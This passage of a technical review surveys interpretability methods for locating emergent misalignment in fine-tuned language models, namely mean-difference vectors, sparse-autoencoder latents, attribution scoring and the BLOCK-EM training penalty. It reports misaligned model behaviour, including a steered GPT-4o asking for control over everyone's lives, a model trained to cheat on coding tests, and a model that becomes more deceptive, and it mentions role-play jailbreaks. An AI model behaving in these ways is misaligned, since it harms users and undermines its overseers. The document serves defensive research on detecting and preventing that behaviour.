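Later papers also describe the vector differently. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mean difference over the misaligned model's own activations, which this report would call a between-response difference. Nadaf describes it as a contrast between that model and its starting point, which would be a between-model difference. Between-model differences could also be similar across fine-tunes because all of the fine-tuned models had learned to give short pieces of advice.

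In one of Nadaf's model organisms, the weights added by fine-tuning wrote a single direction into the residual stream. Its cosine similarity with the mean-difference vector was only 0.04. Removing the mean-difference vector from the output of these weights reduced misalignment from 17% to 13%, far less than removing it from the residual stream. Later layers apparently turned the added direction into something else, which the model then relied on. The mean-difference vector may therefore be a good target for ablation even if fine-tuning didn't insert the trait there.

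Drake and Eberstadt ran their own tests on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, using a vector equal to the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned ones. In a model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own vector reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%. That is a clear effect, but much weaker than the fall to 0.25%.

They also took a vector from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. This made 2.83% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They built a second vector from contrasting system prompts, without using any of their evaluation answers. It also caused broad misalignment, although it overlapped only modestly with the first. Since two rather different vectors can produce similar behaviour when added, a vector that produces the trait is not necessarily the model's only direction for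 it.

Pushing activations away from the vector during training, known as negative steering, increased misalignment instead of reducing it. With medical data and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Random directions caused no such rise. Because negative steering applies a fixed push, the model could learn to compensate for it. Projection, which removes the entire component along the vector, may not create the same incentive.

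### A subspace from the untouched model

A vector computed from a misaligned model could be a by-product of fine-tuning. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

The model first wrote a response under a neutral system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. It then read the same response twice. One system prompt described the speaker as a writer who gives dangerously reckless guidance, and the other as a writer who gives careful guidance. Subtracting the average activations gave one difference for each prompt and layer:

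$$\delta = \bar h^{\,\text{reckless}} - \bar h^{\,\text{careful}}$$

Unlike a between-model or between-response difference, this one keeps both the model and the response text fixed and changes only the description of the speaker. This rules out the differences in wording and length that can distort a vector computed from reckless and careful answers. It does not show whether the model would act on the description.

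Nadaf did this for 12 prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Averaging the differences would have given one vector per domain. Nadaf instead kept the four directions that best accounted for the differences, so each domain had a four-dimensional subspace. The overlap of two subspaces of dimension $k$, with perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$, is

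$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert U_a^\top U_b \rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.513 across pairs of domains, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces.

Nadaf's own control shows that agreement across domains is not enough to tie a subspace to misalignment. Subspaces built the same way from contrasts in writing style, such as formal and casual, overlapped even more across domains (0.801), because a formal sentence looks much the same in medicine and in code. The more useful figure is the overlap between the directions the domains shared for recklessness and those they shared for style, which was 0.182. For topic, it was 0.097. The recklessness directions are therefore mostly distinct from style, but they clearly contain some of it, since a random overlap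 would be only about 0.0016.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while projecting a four-dimensional version of the subspace out of layers 18, 24 and 30 at every step. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the leading direction to the original model without fine-tuning.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
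| Subspace projected out during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace projected out during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Leading direction added to the original model, highest dose | 45.4% |
| Random vector added to the original model, same dose | 0.0% |

The first three rates each come from 2,100 answers over three training runs. The result also held for a second training epoch and for a model trained on extreme-sports advice. Coherence rose from 86 to 96 without the subspace, so incoherent answers don't explain the fall to zero. Nadaf also added the direction at strengths from 10% to 30% of the typical length of an activation. Misalignment rose steadily from 0% to 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent.

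Intervening on the weights did not work. At each training step, the gradient specifies how the weights should change to fit the data better. Nadaf removed the part of the gradient that would have let the output weights change along the subspace, and 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the filter. This agrees with the figures for Soligo's added direction. In both cases, the directions that fine-tuning writes seem to differ from those that carry the trait later on. However, the two interventions were not exactly matched, because the gradient experiment trained only two types of weight matrix, compared with seven in the activation experiment.

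These results show that the trait did not form when the subspace was unavailable. They do not show where the trait is represented once it has formed, and projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment. The evidence also comes from a four-dimensional subspace in one 14-billion-parameter model, so it only indirectly supports ablating a single mean-difference vector.

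The random control is also weaker than it looks. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space contains on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, and the recklessness subspace contained considerably more. Removing any four heavily used directions might disrupt training. Nadaf ruled out one version of this explanation, that the effect came from removing the direction for the model's usual assistant character. The subspace overlapped substantially with that direction, but removing only the part perpendicular to it still prevented all misalignment.

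The model also failed to learn the harmful advice it was being trained to give. Its score for giving such advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to zero. Since the judge used the same alignment scale for this score, the fall may be the same result measured again. It could also mean that the model had lost the ability to play any bad character, which would be a side effect.

### AxBench and the choice of latent

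None of this compares the vector with latents directly. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to make such comparisons, using two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a list of automatically written labels for SAE latents. For each concept, another language model wrote answers that included it, and the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as negative examples.

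The first task, detection, was to score passages by whether they contain the concept. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive passage scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The second task was steering. Each method added its direction while the model answered unrelated instructions, and a judge rated each response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

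| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The vector did better in both comparisons, but much of the gap in detection came from how the latent was chosen. When Wu and colleagues picked the latent using the same labelled examples, detection rose to 0.917 (third row). So in most cases the dictionary did contain a latent that tracked the concept, but the automatic labels had led to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the SAE's weak performance to poor labels.

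The high score for word counts is another reason for caution. If counting words detects the concepts almost as well as reading the activations does, most of those concepts are probably tied to particular vocabulary. Harmful advice is harder to recognise from vocabulary, since a reckless answer and a careful one can both be about insulin.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. The latents chosen on labelled examples scored slightly lower than the originals. The vector's advantage also varied by layer. At layer 20 of the larger model, the vector scored 0.322 and the SAE 0.191, but at layer 31 the scores were 0.158 and 0.140. Both methods scored far below asking the model to include the concept.

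*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a reply to *AxBench*, distinguishes latents that are active when a concept appears in the input from latents that affect the model's output. Few latents do both, so a researcher who picks latents by when they are active will often pick ones that are useless for steering. Filtering latents by their effect on the output nearly tripled SAE steering scores. With this filter, SAEs beat every other method that acts on activations at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 90.7% of the best score at layer 20.

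This is a serious objection to a general claim that SAEs steer badly. But this kind of filter also drops some concepts from the average, and the remaining ones may be easier. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found markedly better steering scores in all three models tested after selecting latents by how they changed the model's confidence in its next token.

Newer work suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the filter. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested a method that considers both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. On AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, its average score across different amounts of filtering was 30.5% higher than the output-based filter's and 23.2% higher than the score with no filter. The output-based filter therefore scored about 6% lower than no filter in that setting.

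*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy for steering. Latents whose directions were close to that of a linear classifier tended to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, even when their own scores were lower. If finding the right latents requires labelled examples, a supporter of mean-difference vectors could reasonably ask why one shouldn't simply use the direction computed from those examples.

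AxBench does not show which target is better for ablation, because it tested only steering. The concepts it used were also properties of text, and none came from fine-tuning.

### Detecting misalignment during training

A more recent comparison does concern fine-tuned traits. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) wanted to tell from activations alone whether a model was becoming misaligned. They computed seven mean-difference vectors from the original model, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by contrasting system prompts that encouraged each trait with ones that discouraged it.

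They then tracked how far the average activation moved along each vector during training and used those seven measurements to predict the misalignment rate. They called a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) dangerous if its misalignment rate exceeded 6%. On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to fit the predictor, the method missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

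Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of directions mattered. SAE-based versions missed between 31.8% and 41.9%. However, Nghiem and colleagues trained these SAEs from scratch with only 256 latents each, far fewer than in the dictionaries researchers usually study. The comparison is better evidence of what is easy to build for a new model than of what a large SAE could do.

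In a test by Nghiem and colleagues, a single vector for an evil persona missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Harmless fine-tuning can also move activations a long way, and one vector was often not enough to distinguish it from harmful fine-tuning. This weakens the claim that a single mean difference captures the trait. Nghiem and colleagues also only monitored the models, so removing a vector that predicts misalignment in their test might do nothing.

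### How strongly models respond to small changes

Another kind of experiment tests whether a direction represents something the model uses. A small push to the activations in a random direction at an early layer often makes little difference by the last layer. If the model uses what a direction represents, a smaller push than a random direction would need might cause a large response.

Researchers tested mean-difference vectors on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They computed vectors for changing English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female, using thirty matched prompts on each side. They then rotated the activation at the last token towards each vector, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. That later activation began to respond at much smaller angles for mean-difference vectors than for SAE latents, most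 of which behaved like random directions.

The difference remained when the experimenters measured changes in the predicted next token, pushed at a later layer, or used latents that were strongly active on the opposite class, such as Mandarin latents on English prompts. In Qwen, rotating by about 20 degrees towards the Mandarin vector made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

Still, the comparison is somewhat biased towards the vectors, because switching language affects every word that follows, while a single latent may represent something much smaller, such as one grammatical form. In that case, we should expect a small response to the latent. The experiment also covered languages and gender, so it is unclear whether vectors for a trait such as recklessness would stand out as clearly.

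### Directions that do not transfer

Li and colleagues raise the main objection to the convergence result: they suspected that the vectors agreed because the training sets resembled one another. In the medical, financial and sports datasets, people ask for advice and get bad answers, whereas in the insecure-code dataset they ask for code. Li and colleagues also rewrote some of the advice as code to separate format from content. They computed misalignment directions for fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and compared them across layers.

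| Model | Training sets | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

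The most informative comparison is in the fifth row, where the medical content was the same in both sets and changing only its format lowered the similarity to 0.46. Aesthetic preferences have little to do with medicine, yet in a conversational format they gave a direction very close to the medical one. At least part of what the vectors shared was therefore related to format. Changing the format also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, so format is linked to how strongly the trait forms.

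Li and colleagues then tried ablation on the Olmo model they had trained on bad medical advice. Without ablation, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

The first of these changes is hard to interpret because the model was hardly misaligned to begin with, at 4.48%, and the rate fell by only about three percentage points. The rise is more substantial, since the rate more than tripled. But none of the three conditions removes a random direction, which would show whether this model becomes more misaligned when almost any direction is removed.

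The geometry suggests that the rise had little to do with the medical direction. Let $v$ be the medical direction and $u$ the insecure-code direction, both of length 1. Projecting out $u$ changes the medical trait signal to

$$v \cdot h' = v \cdot h - (v \cdot u)(u \cdot h)$$

With $v \cdot u$ at about −0.04, ablating $u$ changes the medical signal by only about 4% of the component along $u$, so the signal stayed almost the same unless that component was extremely large. Presumably $u$ also encoded something else that had been suppressing harmful answers. It might, for instance, relate to whether the model replies in prose or code, since Drake and Eberstadt found that models trained on insecure code often answer ordinary questions with code. Li and colleagues did not identify what it was.

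They also questioned how well the vector tracks the trait within one model. They made small changes to the evaluation questions, such as adding random tokens or rewording them, and checked whether the activation's component along the vector predicted how harmful the answers became. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement in order and 0 for none, ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction they fitted to the judge's graded scores predicted harmfulness better in all six comparisons, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. The mean difference discards how harmful each answer was, information that evidently helps. The fitted direction is still a single direction, so these results are stronger evidence against the mean difference than against linear directions in general.

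Nadaf's overlap of 0.479 between the medicine and code subspaces may be compatible with the near-zero similarities Li and colleagues found. Nadaf read the subspaces from one original model, using descriptions of reckless and careful speakers, while Li and colleagues computed theirs from models already trained on different data. The original model could represent a reckless speaker similarly in both domains even if fine-tuning on code mostly changes something else. Alternatively, a code-trained model's misaligned answers may also differ from its aligned ones in format, in which case the mean difference would partly reflect format.

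The convergence claim still holds in a narrower form, for models trained on conversational data. Li and colleagues reproduced the high similarities for such data in two other models, so the agreement isn't specific to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf found that three advice-trained models changed in similar directions (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly altered models), and Haseeb and Tahir traced such directions to some of the same attention heads. For the medical model, a vector from a sibling trained on bad financial advice is probably a reasonable target, but targeting one from a sibling trained on insecure code could make the medical model's advice worse.

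## The case for sparse-autoencoder latents

A researcher has to decide what to contrast before computing a mean-difference vector. Supporters of SAEs see this as a serious limitation when a model behaves in a way nobody expected. An SAE's dictionary already contains directions for many concepts, so a researcher can compare a model before and after fine-tuning on all of them at once and see which ones changed. The researcher may also find that an apparently single trait has several parts, which a mean difference adds together into one vector.

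In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish between acting on a known concept and discovering an unknown one. In AxBench, where SAEs did poorly, the researchers had chosen the concepts in advance. SAEs have done better at finding which concepts matter, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people engage with it. A method that needs a labelled concept first can't easily do this.

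The medical model falls in between. Researchers know its trait because they put it there, but they don't know what the model represents when it shows the trait. The argument from discovery is therefore a good reason to use a dictionary to generate hypotheses about the trait, but a weaker reason to think that the latents found this way are the best targets for ablation.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

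The best-known example of such a search is Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-4o. They trained their SAE on the base model, which has had no chat training, because they expected the representations that determine how fine-tuning generalises to form during pre-training. They used 136 billion tokens of pre-training text and allowed 64 active latents per token. They then applied the same SAE, unchanged, to the chat model and its fine-tuned versions.

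The researchers first ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts likely to bring out misalignment, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system message and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They averaged these differences over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They then ranked the latents by average increase in activation and kept the top 1,000. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

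Next, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at every token, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment. A strength that is mild for one latent may make the model incoherent for another, so they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for each latent and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Their final set was the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly at their chosen strengths. Steering negatively with these latents also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

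### The toxic persona and the sarcasm latents

Wang and colleagues labelled the latents by reading the text on which each was most active, with help from another language model. They also repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data, to see whether the same latents would still rank highly without any questions about misalignment.

| Latent | Description | Rank from fine-tuning data alone |
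|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | 795 |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Outside the top 1,000 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 |
| #249 | Understatement | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing reviews | 316 |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Outside the top 1,000 |

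Latent #10 had the strongest effect. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is strongly active on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, particularly those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these role-play jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with one of 0.93. When steered with this latent, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character and, when offered a single wish, asked for control over everyone's lives.

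Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 is active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice, #31 on satire in reported speech, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Their decoder directions are more similar to one another than random directions would be, but not identical. A researcher trying to explain harmful medical advice would probably not think in advance to contrast sarcastic and sincere text. In hindsight the link is plausible, because a satirical health guide contains much the same sentences as sincere bad advice.

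Based on these findings, Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-4o learns many characters during pre-training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen the characters likely to give it, and because those characters also do other harmful things, the model would become broadly misaligned. In support, they found that steering the original model with latent #10 made it better at predicting all the incorrect-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all the correct ones. Training on bad advice would therefore reward the model for making this latent more active.

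### Different latents, different misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues also used a wider set of questions to measure several kinds of misbehaviour separately. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations to break the law but did not increase factual errors. Steering with latent #31, for sarcasm and satire, produced factual errors.

The fine-tuned models varied too. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to raise the activations of latents #31 and #55, while training on subtly wrong advice raised #249, the latent for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers, which fits the finding that #55 was the most effective latent at producing them. However, the comparison used only one training run per dataset, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single latent.

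Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar variety in open models. They steered Gemma 2 9B with each of its three most effective latents in turn, using the same prompt. One latent produced grandiose declarations of power, another produced rigid rules about gender, and the third produced calls for mass mobilisation. Averaging all misaligned answers would mix these differences.

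A dictionary can also show what two kinds of behaviour have in common. Danilov and colleagues compared Gemma-3-4B in its default assistant role, in assigned roles such as a janitor or a dog, and while writing stories. After filtering, the assigned roles shared 30, 44 and 24 latents with the assistant at three successive layers, while the stories shared 1, 7 and 4. This overlap would be hard to see in a mean difference between an assigned role and the assistant, because subtracting one from the other would largely cancel what they shared.

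Mean differences can also separate the parts of a trait once someone knows what they are. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues computed separate vectors for specific kinds of misalignment and found that these worked as well. The advantage of the autoencoder's dictionary is that it can suggest which kinds to look for.

### Telling misaligned models from aligned ones

The change in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among the GPT-4o fine-tunes that Wang and colleagues examined. For the most relevant latents, the average activation on a single prompt was enough to classify a model accurately. These results are less impressive than they sound, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the latents partly for their increased activation in many of the same misaligned models.

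Two other results are more convincing. When only 5% of the training examples contained bad health advice or insecure code, latent #10 was already substantially more active, although the model scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. The latent also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

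Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave answers that the judge called misaligned, even though latent #10 was not very active. Those models were often incoherent as well, and Wang and colleagues think something other than emergent misalignment was happening.

They concluded that SAEs had let them progress faster than simpler methods would have. This is their judgement of how the research went, and they did not run a controlled comparison. It also leaves out the time and compute needed to train the dictionary, which a mean-difference vector does not require.

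They also describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a judge could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough for the original SAE to remain useful. In a real audit, auditors might not know what to look for. The last column of the table is encouraging because the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents were all among the top 100 without any misalignment questions. But someone would still have had to recognise them among dozens of other latents, and testing their effects required a way to measure misalignment.

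### Why the largest changes may not be the causes

Fine-tuning also changes latents unrelated to the trait. Vetter and colleagues studied four open models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice from the same domain, which cancels changes due only to the subject. Even so, most of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most seemed unrelated to alignment. Many had to do with conversation structure or particular tokens.

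Of 126 latents chosen as promising from their descriptions, 25 (20%) caused misalignment when used for steering. A latent's rank by activation change did not correlate with how well it steered. Random latents from the same lists caused almost no coherent misalignment. In three of the models, the random latents' best rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by description. So the ranking narrowed the search, but finding effective latents among those that remained depended largely on the descriptions.

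Dupre la Tour and Mossing identify the same weakness in the method used on GPT-4o. A latent's activation may rise sharply because the fine-tuned model writes shorter paragraphs, even if the latent doesn't make the model's advice any worse. Another latent's activation may rise only slightly and still have a large effect, because later layers are very sensitive to it. If this second latent isn't in the top 1,000, nobody will steer with it and discover its effect.

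Their alternative estimates how much each latent's direction contributed to a particular answer. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a misaligned answer $C$, which is higher when the model considers the answer less likely. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, with length 1. Resetting the component along $d_i$ to its average changes the activation by

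$$\Delta a_t = -\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\, d_i$$

This is the projection to the average described earlier, applied to a decoder direction. To estimate its effect without ablating each latent in turn, they use the gradient $g_t$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves in any direction. For a small change, the loss changes by about $g_t \cdot \Delta a_t$, so

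$$\Delta L \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}$$

This attribution score takes one gradient calculation to get $g_t$, then two dot products per latent. The score is large and positive if the activation is well above average along $d_i$ and moving further along $d_i$ would make the misaligned answer more likely. Ranking by activation change alone ignores the effect on the answer, while ranking by the gradient alone would favour directions that could produce the answer even if they played no part in producing it.

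The activation in the earlier example is $(5, 2)$. If the average is $(1.5, 2)$ and the gradient is $(-0.3, 0.1)$, latent A, with direction $(1, 0)$, is 3.5 above average and has a slope of $-0.3$, so its score is 1.05. Latent B, with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, is 2.1 above average and has a slope of $-0.1$, so its score is 0.21. A's score is five times B's, even though A is less than twice as far above average. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, resetting the component along A's direction would cut the answer's probability to about 35% of its original value, and doing the same for B would cut it to about 81%.

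A direction can score highly simply because it helps the model write about medicine. To reduce this problem, Dupre la Tour and Mossing also sampled an answer $C'$ without the trait to the same prompt and subtracted its score. They averaged the scores over the tokens of the prompt, where the activations are the same whichever answer follows. If $g'_t$ is the gradient for $C'$, the difference at each token is therefore

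$$\delta_{i,t} - \delta'_{i,t} = -\big((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

The method excludes any direction that makes both answers equally likely. It also needs only one model, provided that model sometimes shows the trait and sometimes doesn't, whereas ranking by activation change requires a second, closely related model.

The approximation fails when the gradient changes a lot between the current activation and the average. Suppose the medical model gives reckless advice whenever the trait signal exceeds 1, and the signal is currently 5. Reducing the signal slightly does nothing, so the gradient and the score are both close to zero, even though resetting it to the average would remove the behaviour. The same can happen if the activation carries the trait twice and either copy is enough to cause the behaviour. A low attribution score is therefore weak evidence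 that a direction is irrelevant.

### A latent for provocation

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first tried attribution on the model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They compared the 100 latents that had the highest attribution differences to the 100 whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Many were associated with output words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

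The second case was a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of answers, attribution again found more latents that changed the behaviour than selection by activation change did, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the gap to widen when a model learns many different behaviours at once, because more of the activation changes will then be unrelated to the behaviour under study.

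The same latent, which the researchers call the "provocative" latent, ranked first in both cases. It was also the strongest latent for steering towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It is most active on emotionally charged political writing, and its associated output words include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable".

Provocation is a cause that nobody would have thought to label here, because bad health advice and excessive agreement with a user do not obviously share it. With a separate mean-difference vector for each, researchers would have found the connection only if they had thought to compare the two.

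But the steering figures may exaggerate this latent's role. Steering with it produced aggressive answers, often with violent or extreme rhetoric, and a judge might well call these misaligned regardless of what caused the original model's bad advice. The attribution score is better evidence that the latent's direction mattered in the original answers, because it uses activations that occurred without steering, but it is still only an estimate.

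### Holding latents down during training

If a few latents drive emergent misalignment, keeping them from changing during fine-tuning should prevent the trait. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this with their method, BLOCK-EM, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an SAE of about 131,000 latents at layer 20.

They fine-tuned one copy of the model on bad financial advice and compared it with the original on the same 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used. They first selected the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most. They then steered with each latent in both directions to test whether it could induce misalignment in the original model and repair the misaligned one. They kept up to 40 latents from each group and adjusted the steering strength for each, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. For their main results, they considered only latents that had some effect in both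 tests and chose the 20 that best repaired the misaligned model.

They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model with an extra penalty. Let $K^+$ contain the chosen latents that had risen and $K^-$ those that had fallen. The new training loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{ft}} - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k^{\text{ft}}\big)^2\Big]$$

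Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $z_k^{\text{ft}}$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ are latent $k$'s strengths in the fine-tuned and original models on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The average is over the tokens of the training answers. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves from its original strength in the direction associated with misalignment, so the latents can stay as active as they were before fine-tuning.

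Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of 29 prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21% with $\lambda$ at 1,000 and to 2.8% with $\lambda$ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty.

The same 20 latents also worked for other training data. Across six domains, including health, law and vulnerable code, a penalty of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by a relative 4.14%. The models still learned to give bad advice in the domain they were trained on, but mostly did not become misaligned elsewhere. Nadaf's model, by contrast, lost both the narrow behaviour and the broad one, possibly because Nadaf's projection removed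 everything along the chosen directions, while the penalty allows the original activity to remain. The models and training data also differed.

As a control, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 random latents, which did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 with the largest activation changes reduced it only partly, which is further evidence that activation change alone is a poor way to choose latents. Their method reduced misalignment less when they shuffled which latents they penalised for rising and which for falling. When they varied the number of latents from 1 to 20, misalignment fell sharply at around 13. The three latents added just before that point had little effect on their own, so the drop seems to have depended on the set as a whole.

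BLOCK-EM also offered a better trade-off than steering during or after training, or penalising changes in the model's outputs. However, none of these alternatives applied the same one-sided penalty to a mean-difference vector. The results show that the chosen latents are a good target for a training penalty, but a mean-difference vector might have worked just as well.

### How misalignment came back

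The suppression did not last when training continued. After two passes through the financial data with $\lambda$ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout, so renewed activity in the blocked latents did not cause the misalignment to return. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations.

The first possibility was that the latents had changed meaning as the model changed. They think this is unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed layer-20 activations well. That is fairly weak evidence, since an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even if the model now uses some of the SAE's directions differently.

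They then tested whether later layers had learned to work around the penalty. Misalignment still returned when they froze every layer after layer 20, so it could return without changes to those layers.

The remaining possibility was that other directions at layer 20 carried the trait. In the model whose misalignment had returned, they replaced the layer-20 activation at each generated token with the original model's activation for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, no answers were incoherent, and the model refused 2% of the prompts. So the altered later layers could not produce the trait without altered activations from layer 20. Because this replaced the whole activation, it could not show which directions carried the trait.

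To find candidates, the researchers repeated the latent search on this model. They scored each latent by adding the increase in misalignment from inducing to the decrease from repairing. The 20 best latents averaged 14%, compared with 24% for the original set. Blocking a larger set of 100 latents, including newly discovered ones, kept misalignment consistently lower during extended training. This suggests that the original 20 covered only some of the directions at layer 20 that can support the trait.

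### What steering leaves open about necessity

Most of the evidence for trait latents comes from steering, and the exceptions did not ablate latents either.

| Result | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Ten latents raise and lower misalignment in GPT-4o | Steering |
| Latent #10 separates misaligned from aligned models | Measurement without intervention |
| Attribution scores, including the provocative latent's | Estimated mean ablation along decoder directions, then steering |
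| 25 of 126 latents cause misalignment in open models | Steering |
| BLOCK-EM reduces misalignment by 93% on average | Training penalty on latents selected by steering |
| Misalignment falls to 0% after it had returned | Replacement of the whole layer-20 activation |

None of these experiments subtracted a latent's own contribution $z_k d_k$ in an already misaligned model and measured how much of the trait remained, so they do not directly show that any of the latents is necessary for the trait.

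Positive steering can be especially misleading on this point because it can have a larger effect than fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 3 27B that, when steered, made 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, while fine-tuning produced at most 35%. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that steering can also bypass the earlier computation that would normally activate the latent.

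Negative steering comes closer to a test of necessity because it acts on the misaligned model. One latent in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three training domains. But a latent's ability to induce misalignment and its ability to reduce it are poor predictors of each other. The strongest latents for inducing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reduce it across domains. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports latents that repair misaligned models but have little ability to make the original model misaligned.

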